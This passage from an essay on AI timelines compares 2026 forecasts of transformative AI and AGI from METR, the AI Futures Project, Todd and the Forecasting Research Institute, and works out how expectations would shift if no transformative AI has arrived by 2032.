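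The other condition is still uncertain. Todd thinks the best argument against AGI by 2030 is that AI will become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay poor at long, ill-defined work that depends on a lot of context. Most office jobs involve a lot of this work. In September 2026 the best models could complete only tasks of about three hours at an 80% success rate. At the recent doubling time of four months, they would reach month-long tasks in the second half of 2028. METR has found similar rates of improvement on the messier tasks in its tests, which counts against the argument, but even those tasks are much tidier than most jobs.

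Forecasters have also had to revise their predictions, mostly towards faster progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks up to 24 hours long with a 50% success rate. By early March METR's rough estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about half that length, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative.

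In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%. METR's findings at Anthropic then implied that AI was speeding up research by more than the scenario had assumed for that date, putting actual progress five months ahead of the scenario on this one measure.

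Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait often think automated researchers would still lack data from other fields, and METR did not examine this. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that AI automates its own research by 2030 and, if it does, a 50% chance that the result soon carries over to other work. The chance of transformative AI soon is then 30%. Raising the 60% to 80% because of METR's findings raises the total only to 40%.

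Some doubters have nevertheless changed their minds. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, although many sceptics remain. The results of 2026 make a long wait much less likely for automated AI research and somewhat less likely for AI that can do everything else.

### How current forecasts compare

Forecasters use different milestones, which they expect in roughly this order:

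- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 timelines update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier. Its three methods, based on time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, gave similar dates.

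The November update made a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to fit METR's findings, puts it in February 2027. If they are right, the hardware slowdown around 2030 will come too late to matter.

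The same update shows how fragile these forecasts are. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecaster's version of the model had assigned the speed-up that METR's findings imply less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues could not confidently explain why the model had been wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before most of the year's strongest results. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by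 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 2047.

To see whether these forecasts have the soon-or-late shape, we can convert them into yearly chances, each of which assumes that the milestone has not yet arrived:

| Forecast | Milestone | Yearly chance at first | Yearly chance later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 24% (to January 2030) | 13% (to January 2035) |
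| Todd, October 2026 | Transformative AI | 15% (to the end of 2029) | 11% (2030–2035) |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | AGI | under 2% (to 2039) | under 3% (2039–2050) |

Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gives a 60% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, so the yearly chance nearly halves. Todd gives 40% to a fast scenario, 30% to a medium one before 2036 and 30% to everything else. If "fast" means by the end of 2029, Todd's estimates imply that the yearly chance falls by only about a quarter, much less than the 73% in the calculation. He warns that his numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day, so even this fall is uncertain.

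The experts' yearly chance of AGI rises over time, so their forecast has no early peak. This may partly be because of averaging. If half the panel expected AGI by 2032 and the other half after 2060, the medians would not show this split. The panel also seems to have underestimated recent progress. Its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at an 80% success rate by 2030, whereas the doubling time Todd uses implies AI will do so in the first half of 2027.

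These forecasts disagree much more about the next few years than about the effect of a hardware slowdown. Someone who thinks AGI has a 2% chance of arriving each year can expect it around mid-century without knowing when chip production will slow.

### If there is no transformative AI by 2032

With the same flat prior as before, the next table shows how expectations would change for someone who has seen no transformative AI by the end of 2032:

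| | No slowdown | Only hardware slows | Hardware and software slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date, seen from the end of 2026 | early 2033 | mid-2034 | late 2038 |
| Chance of no transformative AI by the end of 2032 | 51% | 57% | 63% |
| If there is none, chance by the end of 2037 | 61% | 43% | 17% |
| If there is none, new median date | early 2036 | autumn 2038 | 2047 |

If both hardware and software progress slow, the median date for transformative AI moves back by more than eight years over six years of waiting. Someone who expects both to slow should expect a long wait but still take seriously a one-in-six chance of transformative AI within five years. If AI keeps software research going at its old pace, transformative AI in the 2030s remains more likely than not.

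The reason for a delay matters as much as the date. Todd says a war over Taiwan, an economic crisis or a regulatory crackdown could push back large training runs by several years. Lifland and colleagues want companies and governments to pause frontier development, but their forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a pause or any of these events holds back compute before 2032, developers will have scaled it up by fewer orders of magnitude than the table assumes. Fast growth could then resume later, so it would be a mistake to expect a wait until 2047.

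If compute grows on schedule, reaching 2032 without transformative AI makes a missing idea only slightly more likely. Suppose someone today gives equal probability to the flat prior with both slowdowns and to a missing idea that researchers have a 3% chance of finding each year. The chance of no transformative AI by the end of 2032 is 63% in the first case and 83% in the second, so the probability of a missing idea rises from 50% to 57%. If the person had instead put 15% on each order of magnitude of compute, the probability would rise to about 73%.

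By 2032, how well AI does AI research should tell us more than the date about when transformative AI will arrive. If AI is doing most of the research and algorithms are improving as fast as in 2026, the middle column of the table is the better guide. If people still make the main decisions and progress has slowed along with compute growth, the last column is better, and most of the remaining probability lies in the 2040s and beyond.
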